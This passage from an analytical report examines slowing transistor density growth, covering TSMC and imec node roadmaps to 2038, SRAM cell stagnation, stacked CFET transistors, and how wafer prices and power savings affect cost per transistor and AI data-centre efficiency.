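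The forecasters in the table put density growth at about 25 percent a year. They start from a historical trend in which AI chips' speed per unit of area grew about 35 percent a year, and attribute most of that to density and about 10 percent a year to better design. TSMC's figures for logic support their estimate from N7 in 2018 to N3E in 2023, when density grew 24 percent a year. TSMC's current plans imply growth of about 8 percent a year from N3E to A14 in 2028, about a third of the forecasters' estimate. One of the forecasters expects only 10 to 20 percent a year in future.

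### Whether the slow growth is a pause

If density grows in waves, the eight-year doubling time could be temporary, measured during a flat period. In 2021 Burg and Ausubel wrote that the next wave "is due" and suggested that demand from AI might pay for it.

A seventh wave may already have happened outside Intel. The sixth, measured in Intel's processors, levelled off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre around 2013, and Apple's A14 reached 134 million in 2020. That 13-fold rise in seven years is about the size and speed of the earlier waves, although it compares Intel's computer processors with a phone processor made by TSMC. If so, the slow growth since 2020 is the flat period after the seventh wave.

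But it is already long for a flat period. In the typical pattern of six fast years and three flat ones, any eight years include at least five fast ones, enough to raise density almost sevenfold. By TSMC's figures, chip density grows only 1.8-fold from 2020 to 2028, and logic density only 2.4-fold.

Burg and Ausubel also extrapolated from the timing of the six waves, which they called a "speculative leap", and projected one or possibly two more waves before density levels off. If the rise to 2020 was one of these, at most one is left. None of the density gains TSMC has stated for its nodes through 2029 is large enough to start another wave.

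## Why each new node adds less, and what is planned to 2040

Engineers used to double logic density by shrinking every length in a standard cell to 0.7 times its old value. The most important lengths are the distance from one gate to the next (the contacted poly pitch, or CPP), the distance from one wire to the next (the metal pitch), and the cell height. All three still shrink, but by much less. From N2 to A14, imec expects the CPP to fall by only 6 percent and the cell height by 13 percent. Its roadmap shows logic density doubling every seven to nine years until about 2040, mostly because cells get shorter. SRAM has been shrinking far more slowly than that.

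### Gates and contacts

Suppose a CPP of 48 nanometres is made up of a 14-nanometre gate, a 7-nanometre spacer on each side of it and a 20-nanometre metal contact. To shrink the pitch to 0.7 of its length, engineers would have to remove about 14 nanometres, the width of both spacers combined.

None of these parts can shrink much. If the gate is very short, the electric fields of the source and drain reach across the channel between them, and current leaks through a transistor that should be off. Thinner spacers raise the capacitance between gate and contact, so the transistor has to move more charge each time it switches. Smaller contacts have more resistance and let less current through.

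Chipmakers have limited the leakage by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In a FinFET, which TSMC used up to and including its 3-nanometre nodes, the channel is an upright fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A use nanosheets, flat strips of silicon stacked above one another, each with the gate on all four sides.

Even so, the CPP has shrunk slowly. TSMC's was 57 nanometres on N7 and is 45 on N3, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* in Tom's Hardware. That is a 21 percent reduction over two full nodes, whereas a single node shrink used to cut the pitch by about 30 percent, which would have brought it to 40.

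### Wires and the machines that print them

When a wire's width and height both shrink to 0.7 times their previous size, its cross-section halves and its resistance per millimetre doubles. The wire is also only 0.7 times as long, so its total resistance rises by about 40 percent. The increase is larger for copper wires because they need a lining to stop the copper from spreading into the surrounding insulation. The lining carries little current and takes up a larger share of the wire as it narrows. Imec proposes switching to ruthenium, with air gaps between the wires to reduce capacitance. According to Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, that change would start at A10, around 2031.

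Lithography separately limits how closely wires can be packed. The finest detail a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. Today's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, and *Always Be Curious* gives their resolution as 13 nanometres. A line and the gap beside it each need that width, so the tightest pitch is 26 nanometres. In practice the limit is 28 to 30 nanometres, according to *Imec sees five semiconductor trends for the 20s decade* (2020).

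The wires on imec's N2 are 22 nanometres apart, so a manufacturer with today's machines has to print the tightest layers in two exposures. The second exposure adds time and cost, and can introduce more defects.

High-NA machines, with an NA of 0.55, resolve 8 nanometres and can print wires 16 nanometres apart in one exposure. Imec and its suppliers have already tuned light-sensitive coatings for single exposures at 22 nanometres. But the first of these machines cost about $400 million, and their optics shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other. One exposure with a mask of the usual size therefore covers about 429 square millimetres, half the usual area. Nvidia's dies of around 800 square millimetres would not fit, so Nvidia would have to use smaller dies or its foundry would have to join two exposures precisely.

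*TSMC Announces A14 Manufacturing Process for 2028*, from All About Industries, reported that Intel plans to use High-NA for 14A, while TSMC will keep using several exposures for A14. These choices suggest that, at least in this decade, High-NA is more a way to make a given pitch cheaply than a requirement for reaching it. Even High-NA could not print the tightest wires imec foresees for A3, 12 nanometres apart, in a single exposure. An NA of 0.75 would be just about enough, and ASML, which makes all EUV machines, has put such a "hyper-NA" system on its roadmap.

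### Shorter cells and fewer fins

When the metal pitch shrinks more slowly, designers can still shorten a cell by removing wiring tracks, but this leaves less room for the transistors underneath.

A standard cell contains a row of n-type transistors and a row of p-type transistors, separated by a gap. A FinFET's current depends on how many fins it has, and fins come only in whole numbers. According to imec's *Logic CMOS scaling*, the most advanced FinFET nodes had two fins in a cell six tracks high. Removing one would halve the current unless the remaining fin were made much taller, and very tall, thin fins are hard to make.

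Nanosheets remove the whole-number problem because designers can make them any width, but narrower sheets still carry less current. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* explains that parasitic capacitance also gets worse as the cell shrinks. The speed of a simple circuit depends on current divided by capacitance, so both effects slow it down.

Engineers can also narrow the gap between the n-type and p-type rows. Imec's first idea was the forksheet, which has an insulating wall in the middle of the cell. To reach a cell height of 90 nanometres, the wall had to be 8 to 10 nanometres thick and survive almost every later etching step. In 2025, imec moved the wall to the edge of the cell, where neighbouring cells share it and it can be about 15 nanometres thick. Imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* describes simulations in which an A10 circuit needs this wall just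 to match the speed of A14 and N2. Much of the engineering effort at future nodes will therefore go into preventing shorter cells from running slower.

### Density from better design

Designers can increase density without printing smaller features by developing the circuits and the manufacturing process together, which the industry calls design-technology co-optimisation. In N5, for example, narrower cells raised density to 1.19 times what CPP and cell height alone would have given, mainly because neighbouring cells needed one fewer dummy gate between them.

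Imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* dates the growing reliance on such methods to about 2005, when shrinking a transistor stopped bringing the usual gain in performance at the same power. TSMC attributes part of what its A14 node offers to its experience with co-optimisation. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* describes a more flexible set of standard cells for that node.

These gains run out because a designer can remove the second dummy gate only once. Moore made the same point in 1975 about the unused space on memory chips.

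### Power wiring on the back

On most chips, power enters at the front and may pass through 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches a transistor. The power wires take up space that signal wires could use, and some of the voltage is lost on the way. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer bonds the front of the wafer to a second wafer, grinds the silicon very thin from behind and builds the power wiring on the back. This leaves the front for signals and lets designers make the cells shorter or pack them more closely.

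TSMC's A16 gives the clearest measure of how much density backside power delivery adds, since little else changes from N2P. The gain, which a foundry can get only once, is 7 to 10 percent, equal to 9 to 13 months of progress if density doubles every eight years.

A larger figure comes from imec's design kit for A14, which lets researchers lay out trial circuits. Silicon Semiconductor's *NanoIC extends its PDK portfolio* attributes an 18 percent area saving over N2 to direct power contacts on the back of the chip. Shrinking a cell from 48 by 132 nanometres to 45 by 115 also reduces its area by 18 percent. The two figures probably describe the same saving, so multiplying them would count it twice.

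Backside power also makes chips harder to cool, because the thinner silicon spreads heat less well and the new wiring sits where the chip used to shed heat. It does little for memory. Reporting from the 2025 conference where Intel's engineers presented 18A's memory, Lapedus wrote that they had found that putting a power connection inside each SRAM cell makes the cell significantly larger.

### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

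An SRAM cell stores a bit in two inverters, made of four transistors, that keep each other in the same state. Two more transistors, called access transistors, connect the inverters to the outside. The access transistors must be weaker than the transistors that pull the stored voltage down, so that reading doesn't flip the bit, but stronger than those that pull it up, so that writing can. This balance has to hold in hundreds of millions of cells, which is harder with smaller transistors because they differ more from one another.

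Most of the techniques that kept logic density rising don't help here. The densest FinFET cells typically already had only one fin per transistor, so designers couldn't remove any more, and they had long since eliminated the spare space. The table shows TSMC's densest cell at each node.

| Node | Volume production | Area of SRAM cell |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | 0.027 µm² |
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 µm² |
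| N3 (first version) | 2022 | 0.0199 µm² |
| N3E | 2023 | 0.021 µm² |
| N2 | late 2025 | 0.021 µm² |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | below 0.017 µm² |

The original N3 had a slightly smaller memory cell, but TSMC gave up that gain with N3E, as Tom's Hardware noted. Press reports disagreed on the cell size for N2, but TSMC's summary of its memory paper, on its research page *Memory*, confirms the larger figure of 0.021 square micrometres. Intel's 18A has a cell of the same size, so the plateau is not limited to TSMC.

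The A14 figure comes from the trade press. 凤凰网's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) presents it as a reported plan, and Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* likewise separates it from what TSMC itself has announced. If it is right, the number of cells per square millimetre will rise by a factor of 0.021 / 0.017 = 1.24 from 2020 to 2028. The doubling time is

8 × ln 2 / ln 1.235 = 26 years

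The true doubling time may be a little shorter, because 0.017 is an upper limit. A cell of 0.0165 would give 23 years. Either way, the whole gain comes at the last step, and there was no lasting reduction in cell size from N5 to N2. In the two years from N7 to N5, the cell shrank fast enough to double the density every 5.5 years.

Complete memory arrays did somewhat better. N2's arrays are 10 percent denser than those of the previous node, at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, partly because TSMC could put 512 cells instead of 256 on each bitline, the wire shared by all the cells in a column. This reduced the number of supporting circuits needed. Each unselected cell leaks a little current onto the bitline, and the combined leakage must not obscure the signal from the cell that the chip is reading. Nanosheets have a better ratio of on-current to off-current, so more cells can share a bitline.

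If cells fill 80 percent of the array on A14, as they do on N2, its arrays will hold about 47 megabits per square millimetre. The node before N2 held about 35, and N5 probably held about the same, since its cell was the same size. At that rate, array density would double in about 18 years.

SRAM's slower scaling limits how much denser a whole chip can become. Leaving analog circuits aside, a chip on N5 might have 70 square millimetres of logic and 30 of SRAM. By TSMC's figures, logic becomes 2.36 times as dense by A14, so it shrinks to 29.6 square millimetres. The SRAM becomes 1.24 times as dense, counting only its smaller cell, and shrinks to 24.3. The whole chip becomes 1.85 times as dense in eight years, which is a doubling time of 9.0 years. If SRAM had kept up with logic, the doubling time would have been 6.5 years. Counting denser SRAM arrays as well as the smaller cell shortens the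 9.0-year estimate to about 8.4 years.

SRAM also slows density growth more over time, because its share of this chip grows from 30 to 45 percent. If logic density then doubled again while SRAM density stayed the same, the chip would become only 38 percent denser.

Chip designers have started to move memory onto separate dies. In 2022, AMD began bonding an extra die of cache memory on top of some of its processors. A memory cell on N5 is as small as one on N2, so a cache die made on the older node loses little density. Imec wants to take this much further with CMOS 2.0, a scheme that splits a chip into stacked layers and reserves the newest node for dense logic. According to Always Be Curious, imec also expects the layer beneath the processor to hold 300 megabits of memory per square millimetre by about 2041, up from 40 today, partly by using memory denser than SRAM.

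SRAM density growth may speed up again after A14. Imec's layouts for A10 show a cell 22 percent smaller than on A14, because of the forksheet wall and a tighter CPP. If A10 arrives three years after A14, cell density would be growing at a rate that doubles it every 8.4 years.

### Imec's roadmap to 2038

Imec, which develops future processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and their equipment suppliers, updated its roadmap in May 2026. The dimensions and dates below come from Tom's Hardware, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

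| Node | Date | CPP | Cell height | Tracks | CPP × height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6 | 6,336 nm² | 1x |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5.5 | 5,175 nm² | 1.22x |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 5.5 | 4,116 nm² | 1.54x |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 4.5 | 3,360 nm² | 1.89x |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 4 | 2,688 nm² | 2.36x |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3 | 1,950 nm² | 3.25x |

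Cell area falls by a factor of 3.25 in twelve years, provided a NAND gate or flip-flop stays the same number of CPPs wide. The doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / ln 3.25 = 7.1 years

Sources disagree about the date for A3. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) also gives 2038, but it relies on Tom's Hardware. Always Be Curious supports 2038 better, because it puts A2, the node after A3, at about 2041. Mujtaba describes an imec chart with A3 in 2040 and A2 in 2043. The better-supported date for the May roadmap is therefore 2038. If A3 arrives in 2040, the doubling time is 8.2 years, or 8.8 years if N2 is counted from 2025, when TSMC started making it. Mujtaba adds that the years on the chart mark the end of development, not the start of production. If that is also true of the May dates, customers will get the chips later than those dates.

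Nearly 60 percent of the gain, measured in doublings, comes from halving the number of tracks. Closer wires supply about a quarter and closer gates less than a fifth. Gate spacing (CPP) does not change between A10 and A5. Wire spacing, calculated by dividing cell height by the number of tracks, also changes little, from about 18 nanometres at A10 to 16 or 17 at A3. Almost all of the density gain in the 2030s therefore depends on rearranging the transistors inside the cell.

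The early part of imec's roadmap agrees well with TSMC's plans. Imec's dimensions make A14 1.22 times as dense as N2, and TSMC states a figure of 1.23 times for logic. Imec's dimensions are still targets for a class of nodes, not measurements of any product. Intel's 18A, for example, has a CPP of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 160 nanometres in its dense version, so a slice of a cell one CPP wide covers 26 percent more area than in imec's N2.

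The roadmap's doubling time of 7.1 years also applies only to logic. In the worst case, where SRAM and analog circuits do not shrink at all, a chip with TSMC's standard mix of the three would become just 53 percent denser by 2038.

### Stacking one transistor on the other

Most of the reduction in tracks depends on the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. It stacks the n-type and p-type transistors, in either order, so the gap between the two rows no longer adds to the cell's height. Imec considers A7 the most likely node for CFETs to start at.

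Stacking transistors does not necessarily double the density, because the lower transistor needs its own contacts, the two layers need vertical connections, and signal wires must still cross the cell. Intel has reported that its experimental CFETs make logic circuits 30 to 50 percent smaller, a density gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Mujtaba gives 1.6 to 1.8 times. On the roadmap, however, A7 is only 1.22 times as dense as A10, because Imec spreads the benefit over several nodes. A3 is 2.1 times as dense as A10.

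Imec is pursuing two ways to build CFETs. In the monolithic method, engineers make both transistors from one tall stack of layers in a single sequence of steps. They have to etch and fill very deep, narrow structures, and the materials in the lower transistor must survive the processing of the upper one. In the sequential method, they pattern the two transistors separately. The steps are easier, but they have to flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the layers hard to align. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* favours the monolithic method as the quicker route to production until alignment improves.

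The same article reports that imec's engineers cut the lower transistor's access resistance from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres and raised its current fivefold by insulating it from the silicon underneath early in the process. The share of lower transistors that survived manufacturing rose from 45 to 85 percent. That is good for a laboratory process, but only about 20 percent of circuits with ten such transistors would work (0.85^10 = 0.197), and a processor has billions. TSMC has built a larger test circuit, with around 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce.

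Speed is another obstacle. Imec's researchers simulated a ring of 15 inverters at A7, A5 and A3 to find out what would keep it as fast as on N2. A7 required lower capacitance around the gate, and A5 also needed the forksheet wall. For A3, they added silicon with a different crystal orientation in each of the two layers, which raised the current by up to 20 percent. Because the target was only to match N2's speed, these denser nodes may not bring faster transistors.

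Heat is also harder to remove, since two transistors share the footprint of one. Chipmakers may decide that a gain of about 22 percent at the first step doesn't justify these difficulties. Imec lists other options for A7, including ordinary nanosheets pushed to their limit and the layered chips of CMOS 2.0. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec proposes double row CFET for the A7 technology node* describes a cell that would make the switch to CFETs more attractive. Two rows of CFETs share one vertical wall of signal wiring, which simplifies manufacturing and reduces the cell's height from 4 tracks to 3.5.

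### IBM's stacked prototype

IBM no longer makes advanced chips in volume, but it still develops processes for others. In June, IBM (2026) announced a stacked design called the nanostack, which it labels 0.7-nanometre, equivalent to A7. IBM says the design fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, nearly twice the density of the 2-nanometre prototype it showed in 2021.

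IBM bonds two wafers together, with the upper transistors offset to the side of the lower ones. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* explains that this lets engineers choose the best channel material for each layer. TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* argues that this approach is better than the monolithic CFET. In theory, stacking transistors directly above one another should give the smallest cell, but TechInsights maintains that it does not in practice. Imec prefers the monolithic method because two layers are hard to align, but IBM reports that its wafers align as needed. Neither side has shown a product, so it is not yet clear which method is better.

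IBM also announced "40 percent scaling" for SRAM, which means a density gain of 67 percent if the figure refers to area saved and 40 percent if it refers to density. Either gain would be larger than the one TSMC plans for A14.

Density doubled in five years between IBM's two chips, but both are prototypes, so the doubling time for chips in volume production may differ. TSMC started volume production of its 2-nanometre node more than four years after IBM's first 2-nanometre chip. For the nanostack, IBM describes a working inverter, the simplest logic gate, and expects production in five years at the earliest. Twice the density of today's 2-nanometre class in 2031 would be somewhat ahead of imec, which projects a gain of 1.89 times in 2033.

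### How earlier roadmaps turned out

In 2020, imec forecast that transistor density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. Over the next five and a half years, as TSMC moved from N5 to N2, its logic density rose 1.9-fold and its chip density 1.5-fold. Doubling every two years would have raised density 6.7-fold over the same period.

The dates of imec's nodes have moved too. In 2022 its chief executive, Luc Van den hove, promised a new generation every two to two and a half years for about 20 years (Singer, 2022). The table compares the roadmap versions since then, using Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, a February 2023 text by imec, and, for the 2025 version, PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*.

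| Version | A7 | First CFETs | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and early 2023 | about 2030 | about 2032 | 2036 |
| 2025 | – | – | 2039 |
| May 2026 | 2033 | about 2033 | about 2041 |

Since the 2022 version of the roadmap, A2 has slipped from 2036 to 2041, so it is a year further away now than it was then. A7 has slipped by three years, and N2, which was planned for 2024, arrived in late 2025.

Part of the slip may only reflect a change in node names. The 2022 roadmap paired CFETs with A5 and the current one pairs them with A7, so CFETs themselves have moved by only about a year. But imec has also raised its target cell height at A10, from 90 nanometres in June 2025 to 98 in the 2026 roadmap, which makes the cell about 9 percent larger if the CPP is the same.

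High-NA is also arriving later than expected. In early 2023, imec expected the machines to be in volume manufacturing in 2025 or 2026. Intel's second-generation machine passed its acceptance test in December 2025, and the node that needs it will not start before 2027.

Forecasts can also underestimate how long shrinking will continue. The 2015 edition of the ITRS, the industry's former joint roadmap, predicted that by 2021 making transistors smaller would no longer be worthwhile and manufacturers would layer them vertically instead, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). But TSMC reduced its CPP again after 2021, at N3, and nobody yet sells processors with stacked logic transistors. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) has since replaced the ITRS.

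Given Imec's record since 2020, 2038 is probably an early date for A3. If A3 slips by five years, as A2 has since 2022, logic density on this roadmap will double every ten years.

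## Cost and energy per transistor

A denser node makes transistors cheaper only if density rises by a larger percentage than the price of a wafer. The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* (2026) gives reported prices of about $30,000 for an N2 wafer and $45,000 for an A14 wafer. The A14 wafer would cost 50 percent more for about 20 percent more chip density, so each transistor would cost about 25 percent more. But each transistor would use about 27 percent less power at the same speed, which matters more to some customers than cost does.

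### From wafer price to cost per transistor

Cost per transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of transistors in its working chips:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (chips per wafer × yield × transistors per chip)

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and holds about 640 whole chips of 100 square millimetres. Suppose 90 percent of them work and each has 20 billion transistors. A $30,000 wafer then yields 576 working chips at $52 each, or $2.60 per billion transistors, before packaging and testing.

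If yield stays the same, moving from an old node to a new one multiplies cost per transistor by the wafer price ratio divided by the density ratio. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimated that N3E offered up to 56 percent more density than N5 for about 35 percent more per wafer. At the full 56 percent, each transistor would cost 1.35 / 1.56 = 0.87 times as much, or about 13 percent less. They called this the weakest improvement from any major node in more than 50 years.

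Even that was the best case, because it assumed the densest logic cells. A chip with TSMC's standard mix of circuits becomes only 1.3 times as dense, so its transistors cost about 4 percent more than on N5. The parts that do not shrink cost the full 35 percent more. Patel and Ahmad therefore expected many companies to move only their logic to N3E and keep memory and analog circuits on separate dies made with older processes.

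The 35 percent figure came from industry rumours, but TSMC's spending plans in Arizona roughly support it. TSMC planned to spend $12 billion to $13 billion on an N5 plant there with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, and the remaining $27 billion to $28 billion of the budget on an N3 plant with a capacity of 30,000. Planned spending per unit of monthly capacity was therefore about 40 to 55 percent higher for N3, partly because N3 needs more lithography. The first version of N3 used extreme ultraviolet light for about 25 layers, almost double the number on N5, and N3E still needed 19.

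### The break-even price

A 20 percent density gain lowers the cost per transistor only if the wafer price rises by less than 20 percent. With N2 wafers at $30,000, A14 wafers would have to cost less than $36,000. For an all-logic chip, where TSMC states a density gain of 23 percent, the limit is $36,900.

A lower yield on the new node reduces the break-even wafer price. If 90 percent of chips work on the old node and 80 percent on the new one, a 20 percent density gain multiplies the number of working transistors per wafer by only 1.2 × 80 / 90 = 1.067. The cost per working transistor then rises if the wafer price increases by more than about 7 percent.

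Yield also depends on chip size. Overclock3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000* notes that N2's yield of more than 90 percent applies to small SRAM test chips, and that larger chips always have lower yields. If a wafer had an average of one fatal defect per 1,000 square millimetres, scattered at random, about 90 percent of 100-square-millimetre chips would have no fatal defects, but only 45 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would.

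Shrinking a very large chip can therefore increase the number of good chips per wafer by more than the gain in density. With 20 percent more density, the 800-square-millimetre chip shrinks to 667 square millimetres. The yield rises to 51 percent at the same defect rate, and about 80 chips fit on the wafer instead of 64. The number of good chips grows by about 40 percent, so the wafer price can rise by about 40 percent before each good chip costs more. A designer who keeps the chip at 800 square millimetres and adds transistors gets only the 20 percent gain from density.

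If density doubles every eight years, transistors get more expensive whenever wafer prices rise by more than 9 percent a year. When density doubled every two years, the threshold was 41 percent a year.

TSMC's reported price rises are close to the lower limit even for nodes it already sells. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported 2026 increases of roughly 5 to 10 percent for the 7-nanometre node and newer ones. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) described a reported plan to raise prices on advanced nodes by another 5 to 10 percent in 2027, with a further 10 to 15 percent for customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first ordered. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported increases of 10 to more than 20 percent across several foundries.

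These prices reflect demand as well as manufacturing cost. Culpium's sources said that TSMC's managers, after watching memory makers charge more, told their sales teams to find ways to do the same. TSMC told Culpium that it does not comment on pricing and that its strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic".

### What the reported prices imply

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices for nodes spanning two decades. The table combines some of these prices with Patel and Ahmad's estimate, later press reports and the chip-density gains based on TSMC's figures. It assumes equal yields.

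| Step | Reported wafer price | Price factor | Chip-density gain | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | $10,000 to $16,000 | 1.60x | 1.54x | +4% |
| N5 to N3E | 35% increase | 1.35x | 1.3x | +4% |
| N3 to N2, low N3 price | $20,000 to $30,000 | 1.50x | 1.15x | +30% |
| N3 to N2, high N3 price | $27,000 to $30,000 | 1.11x | 1.15x | −3% |
| N2 to A14 | $30,000 to $45,000 | 1.50x | 1.2x | +25% |

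TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) compares conflicting press reports and is the source of both N3 prices. The lower price may be older, since rumours put N3 at $18,000 to $20,000 when it entered production in 2022. Comparing a launch price from 2022 with one from 2025 mixes the cost of a new node with three years of general price rises.

The price for A14 is the least certain. According to Tom's Hardware, the Taiwanese newspaper China Times originally gave $45,000 as an upper limit for unnamed nodes beyond 2 nanometres. Tom's Hardware took those nodes to mean A16, while TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* applied the figure to both A16 and A14. The News International names no source for its A14 figure. If the price is for A16, which is at most 10 percent denser than N2P, transistors would cost at least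 36 percent more on A16 than on N2P.

Price rises on N2 would also narrow the gap, though they wouldn't make A14 transistors any cheaper. If N2 wafers cost $36,000 by 2028 and A14 wafers cost $45,000, a transistor would cost only 4 percent more on A14.

Prices vary by customer and factory. Tom's Hardware says Apple probably pays less than others because it buys so much. According to TrendForce, AMD has said that chips from Arizona cost 5 to 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. At the top of that range, the higher price can cancel the savings per transistor from a 20 percent density gain.

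Analysts have argued for more than a decade that transistors stopped getting cheaper at the 28-nanometre node. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor has stayed flat across generations since that node. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company developing stacked chips, reached a similar conclusion in 2014. But Greg Yeric of Arm objected, in a conference talk reported by Cadence, that all the charts showing rising costs came from one model by the consultancy IBS. Outsiders struggle to settle the question because foundries publish so little about their costs.

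Design adds a fixed cost that wafer prices leave out. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of $725 million to develop a 2-nanometre chip, though it says the figure probably covers a whole family of products. That adds about $7 per chip if spread over 100 million phone processors, but $725 per chip if spread over a million, which is far more than the silicon costs in the $52 example.

A foundry can also lower costs without a new node. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Zhang put the cost benefit of N3C, a cheaper variant of the 3-nanometre process, at around 10 percent. If density doubles every eight years and wafer prices stay constant, the cost per transistor takes about 15 months to fall by 10 percent.

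### Dennard scaling and its end

Shrinking a transistor once cut its power use as fast as its area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance it has to charge, V is the supply voltage and f is how many times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 times its old value and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Power becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old value. Area falls to 0.49 as well, so the chip runs 43 percent faster and gives off no more heat per square millimetre.

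This stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, they also have to lower the voltage at which it turns on. Each 60 to 100 millivolt reduction in that threshold lets about ten times as much current leak through a switched-off transistor.

If voltage stays constant, the same shrink gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area. The chip therefore gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre. Keeping the old clock speed reduces the increase to 43 percent. To avoid any increase, designers would also have to leave 30 percent of the transistors idle at any moment. Engineers call these idle transistors dark silicon.

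Cooling is less of a problem at recent nodes, partly because density grows so slowly. Zhang described the trend as about 30 percent less power, 20 percent more density and 15 percent more speed per generation. If a chip ran at the previous generation's speed, its heat per square millimetre would fall by 16 percent (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). The table repeats this calculation for four steps between nodes, using TSMC's stated gains.

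| Step | Extra speed at the same power | Power saved at the same speed | Heat per mm² at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 15% | 30% | 1.08x |
| N2 to A14 | 16% | 27% | 0.88x |
| N2P to A14 | 14% | 23% | 0.92x |
| N2P to A16 | 8–10% | 15–20% | 0.86x to 0.94x |

N5 raised transistor density by more than it cut the power each transistor used, so chips became slightly harder to cool. A14 should make chips easier to cool if designers keep N2's speed, because power per transistor should fall by more than density rises. If they use the whole improvement for speed, each transistor uses as much power as on N2, and heat per square millimetre rises by 20 percent, the same as density.

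The gains over N2P, from Shilov, are smaller because N2P already improves on N2.

### Why speed and power gains do not add up

Speed and power gains are two ways to use the same improvement, so no chip gets both in full. A higher voltage makes transistors switch faster but uses more power. A designer can run A14 at N2's speed and use 27 percent less power, or run it 16 percent faster at N2's power.

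A design can take part of the gain as higher speed and part as lower power. Between those two settings, speed rises by 16 percent while power rises from 0.73 to 1 times that of N2, so power grows roughly with the square of speed. A chip that takes half the extra speed, 8 percent, would use about 0.73 × 1.08² = 0.85 times the power of N2, a saving of about 15 percent.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes a slide in which TSMC claims A14 has 4.2 times the power efficiency of N7, or 1.83 times the speed at the same power. These gains are alternatives, so multiplying them would wrongly suggest a 7.7-fold improvement.

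### Efficiency grows faster than chip density

A 4.2-fold gain in the ten years from N7 to A14 implies a doubling time of

10 × ln 2 / ln 4.2 = 4.8 years

Over the same decade, chip density doubles every 6.8 years and speed at constant power doubles every 11.5 years. Logic density doubles every 4.7 years, about as fast as efficiency.

Since 2020, efficiency has grown faster than both density measures. Excluding N5's 30 percent power saving, the gain from N5 to A14 is 4.2 × 0.7 = 2.9 times, or a doubling every 5.1 years. Over the same period, chip density doubles every 9.5 years and logic density every 6.5. TSMC used the slide to argue that Moore's law is alive, and its A14 figures are still targets. But the 4.2 times total is consistent with the individual nodes, since four power cuts of 30 percent give 1 / 0.7⁴ = 4.2.

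Better design software can add to these gains. According to the slide, automated layout tools and improved wiring cut power use by 7 percent on the same node, about as much as six months of progress at the 4.8-year pace.

### What lower power is worth

A data centre that cannot get more electricity gains most from the power saving. If its chips use 27 percent less power at the same speed, it can run 1 / 0.73 = 1.37 times as many of them. The actual gain would be smaller than 37 percent, because memory, networking and cooling also use power. If the data centre takes the extra speed instead, it gets only 16 percent more computation from the same electricity, but needs no extra chips. Higher density alone wouldn't help, because the data centre could not power the additional transistors.

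Lower electricity bills can also offset the higher cost of transistors. Suppose the silicon for a large processor costs $1,000 on N2 and uses one kilowatt. At the reported prices, the same transistors would cost about $1,250 on A14 and use 270 watts less. If the processor runs all the time and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this saves about $190 a year and recovers the extra $250 in about 16 months. A phone maker has less to gain from lower electricity bills, but can use the lower power to extend battery life.

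Zhang went further and called electricity a data centre's biggest single cost. That is doubtful for AI data centres, since five years of electricity for this processor would cost only about $3,500, while AI processors often sell for tens of thousands of dollars. TSMC also benefits from the claim because it sells the more efficient nodes. For AI data centres, the limited supply of electricity is probably a stronger reason to pay for efficiency than its cost.

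## What slower density growth means for AI compute

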